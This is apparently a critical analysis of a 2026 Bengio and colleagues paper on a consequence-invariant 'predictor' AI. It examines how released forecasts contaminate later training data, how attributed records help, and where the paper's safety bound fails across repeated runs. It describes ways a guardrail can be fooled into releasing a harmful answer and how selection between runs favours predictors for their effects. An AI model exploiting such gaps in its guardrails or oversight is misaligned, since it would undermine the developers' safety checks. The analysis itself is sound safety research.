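Critics of the 2025 version objected that a system with a fixed dataset and no feedback from the outside world would become less accurate over time. Bengio and colleagues allow observations made after the predictor's release to be added to the dataset, as ordinary records, for a later training run. They argue that training gives a predictor no reward for manipulating future data, because the current run uses only the data it started with. This resolves the concern about incentives within a run, but the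 next dataset can still depend on the predictor's released outputs.

The paper's definitions also imply, though it does not discuss this, that consequence-invariance places no restriction on how the first predictor's releases shaped the data for the second run. During the first run, the answers that the predictor will release belong to the future, so a reshuffle can change them. In the second run, the past includes anything that could have caused a record in the enlarged dataset, except the second predictor's own releases. The first predictor's releases could have caused some of the new records, so they belong to the past and every reshuffle has to leave them unchanged.

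The proof that the posterior is invariant also holds for a contaminated dataset. It uses the fact that the dataset lies in the past, and no step depends on whether the records are true. After three real tosses, the learner's belief about the coin is Beta(3, 2), which gives probability 0.2 to heads then tails and the same to tails then heads. After the learner counts 95 of its own draws as real, its belief is Beta(82, 18), which gives each order probability 0.146. Both beliefs treat the two orders alike, as invariance requires, but the forecast probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.82.

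Invariance and clean targets are therefore separate properties, and training can also have clean targets without being invariant. For example, an agency's records of shortages may be entirely accurate, but if it keeps whichever forecaster had the lower loss after publication, it still selects the forecaster for its effect on drivers.

The random walk shows how an accident in one run could persist through later ones. Suppose the first predictor has a flaw that draws the marker towards +5. The enlarged dataset then contains many genuine records of steps from positions below 5, and 75% of those steps go right. If later releases are likely to resemble earlier ones under the prior, the second predictor should give a probability of 3/4 that the next step from such a position goes right. Releasing this forecast through the scaffold makes it come true, and the third dataset then shows the same pattern.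 The mirror reshuffle can't prevent this, because left and right are no longer equally likely given what has already happened.

Asking the question with do() keeps the old pattern from being built into the answer. The posterior then correctly implies that any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 would come true, so the scaffold must choose among them. A scaffold designed to stay close to past forecasts would keep the marker near +5, while one designed to choose even odds would let it wander. The scaffold's rule therefore determines what the next dataset contains. The condition in Bengio's talk, that predictor and world should not interact in both directions, holds within each run but not over the whole sequence.

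### What attributed records repair

Attribution would prevent the coin learner's mistake if the records were worded carefully. The design counts the output of an executed computation as a factual observation, and this includes a predictor's answer. Recording that the predictor returned 0.82 for heads is true and harmless, but recording that heads has probability 0.82 would bring the contamination back as an apparent fact.

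Attribution also helps when a prediction has changed real events. Suppose the petrol agency published no forecast in half the weeks, and stations ran dry in 20% of them. In the other half it published a forecast of 0.2, and stations ran dry in 30% of them. Without a record of the forecasts, the data show shortages in 25% of weeks, which is wrong for both kinds of week. With that record, a second predictor could learn both rates. If the shortage rate rises linearly with the forecast, it could also work out the stable forecast of 0.4. It would still need to rule out other causes of the rise, such as a change in fuel deliveries between the two periods.

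Web text is harder to repair. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the claim that the Earth is flat. They expect a model trained on it in the ordinary way to repeat the claim, and a model trained on records that attribute each claim to its source to learn mainly about the people who make it. This is convincing for the flat Earth because so much other evidence contradicts the claim. But when a claim is obscure, repetition by different sources is evidence for it, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the sources are independent.

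For example, suppose websites are 1.5 times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent sites would multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If all ten copied the claim from one language model that was just as reliable, the correct factor would be only 1.5. Metadata that name ten websites do not show which case applies. A broad prior would allow for a common source, and similar wording would be evidence of one, so the posterior should fall between the two cases. In a later run, the unnamed common source might be an earlier version of the predictor.

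The design also offers a way to handle biased collections of text, because it treats which statements enter the dataset as another variable. If people repost transcripts of misbehaving models twice as often as other transcripts, the posterior could in principle account for this, but only if the data contained enough evidence about what people repost.

All of this relies on accurate records. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said developers would have to secure the pipeline so that text recorded as coming from a certain page really came from it. Asked what might be hardest, Bengio said that statements about hidden facts might drift in meaning during training. For example, the predictor's statement that a compound is toxic might come to mean something slightly different from what a reader takes it to mean. Bengio had arguments that this would not happen but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing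 the meanings with those an ordinary language model would give.

### Whether the safety bound covers a sequence of runs

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training happens to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the probability of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

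probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each band the share is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. Showing that C and R are small is harder than proving this bound.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot over 100 critical turns each, a guardrail predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers this number only as an illustration. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors, so only accidental correlations could make them more common.

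If C × R were one in a million for each of 50 runs, the chance that any run produced a dangerous predictor would be at most 50 in a million. This calculation requires the bound to hold in each run whatever happened in earlier ones. This condition can fail in several ways.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so a contaminated dataset can hide real danger. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and, under a posterior based on clean data, 1% if it releases the answer. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of harm by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds it. If earlier outputs have contaminated the data and the posterior probability of harm from release is 0.2%, the log-odds rise by only 0.7 and the system releases the answer. A predictor that matched this posterior exactly would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that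 their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

The argument for a small R also depends on where training starts. A network with random parameters is very unlikely to contain a coordinated pattern of errors, so the design starts from one instead of a pretrained language model. A developer might save money by starting each run from the previous predictor. The theorem would still hold with R measured at the new starting point, but there would be much less reason to think R was small.

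Developers could also introduce selection between runs. The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment results influence which future predictors are selected, but its formal definition of an invariant training process covers only updates within a run. If a developer kept the training recipe whose predictor had performed best after release, each run could satisfy the definition even though selection between runs favoured predictors for their effects.

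Bengio and colleagues state the guarantee for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. Successive predictors interact because each can affect the data for the next. The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries or the safety of agents built on the predictor. Critics of the 2025 version pointed out that a suitable scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper.

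The theorem also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset so that an honest posterior steers events, and this exclusion matters more for repeated training. Bengio and colleagues think such data would be difficult to select deliberately and very unlikely to arise by accident. That is plausible for a first dataset, collected before any predictor existed, but the claim needs a separate argument once earlier predictors have influenced the dataset.

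Critics have also objected that a system cannot learn causes from passive data alone. The paper's partial answer is to set up small situations in which released predictions affect the outcome, and to include the results in the dataset. These data would help the predictor learn the effects of releasing its predictions, provided people respond similarly outside those situations.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them. One proposal is to search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The tests in the paper all concern single runs. A test of repeated training could start with the random walk. It would release one predictor's forecasts,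 add the resulting steps to the dataset, and train a second predictor from scratch, with and without a record of the released forecasts.
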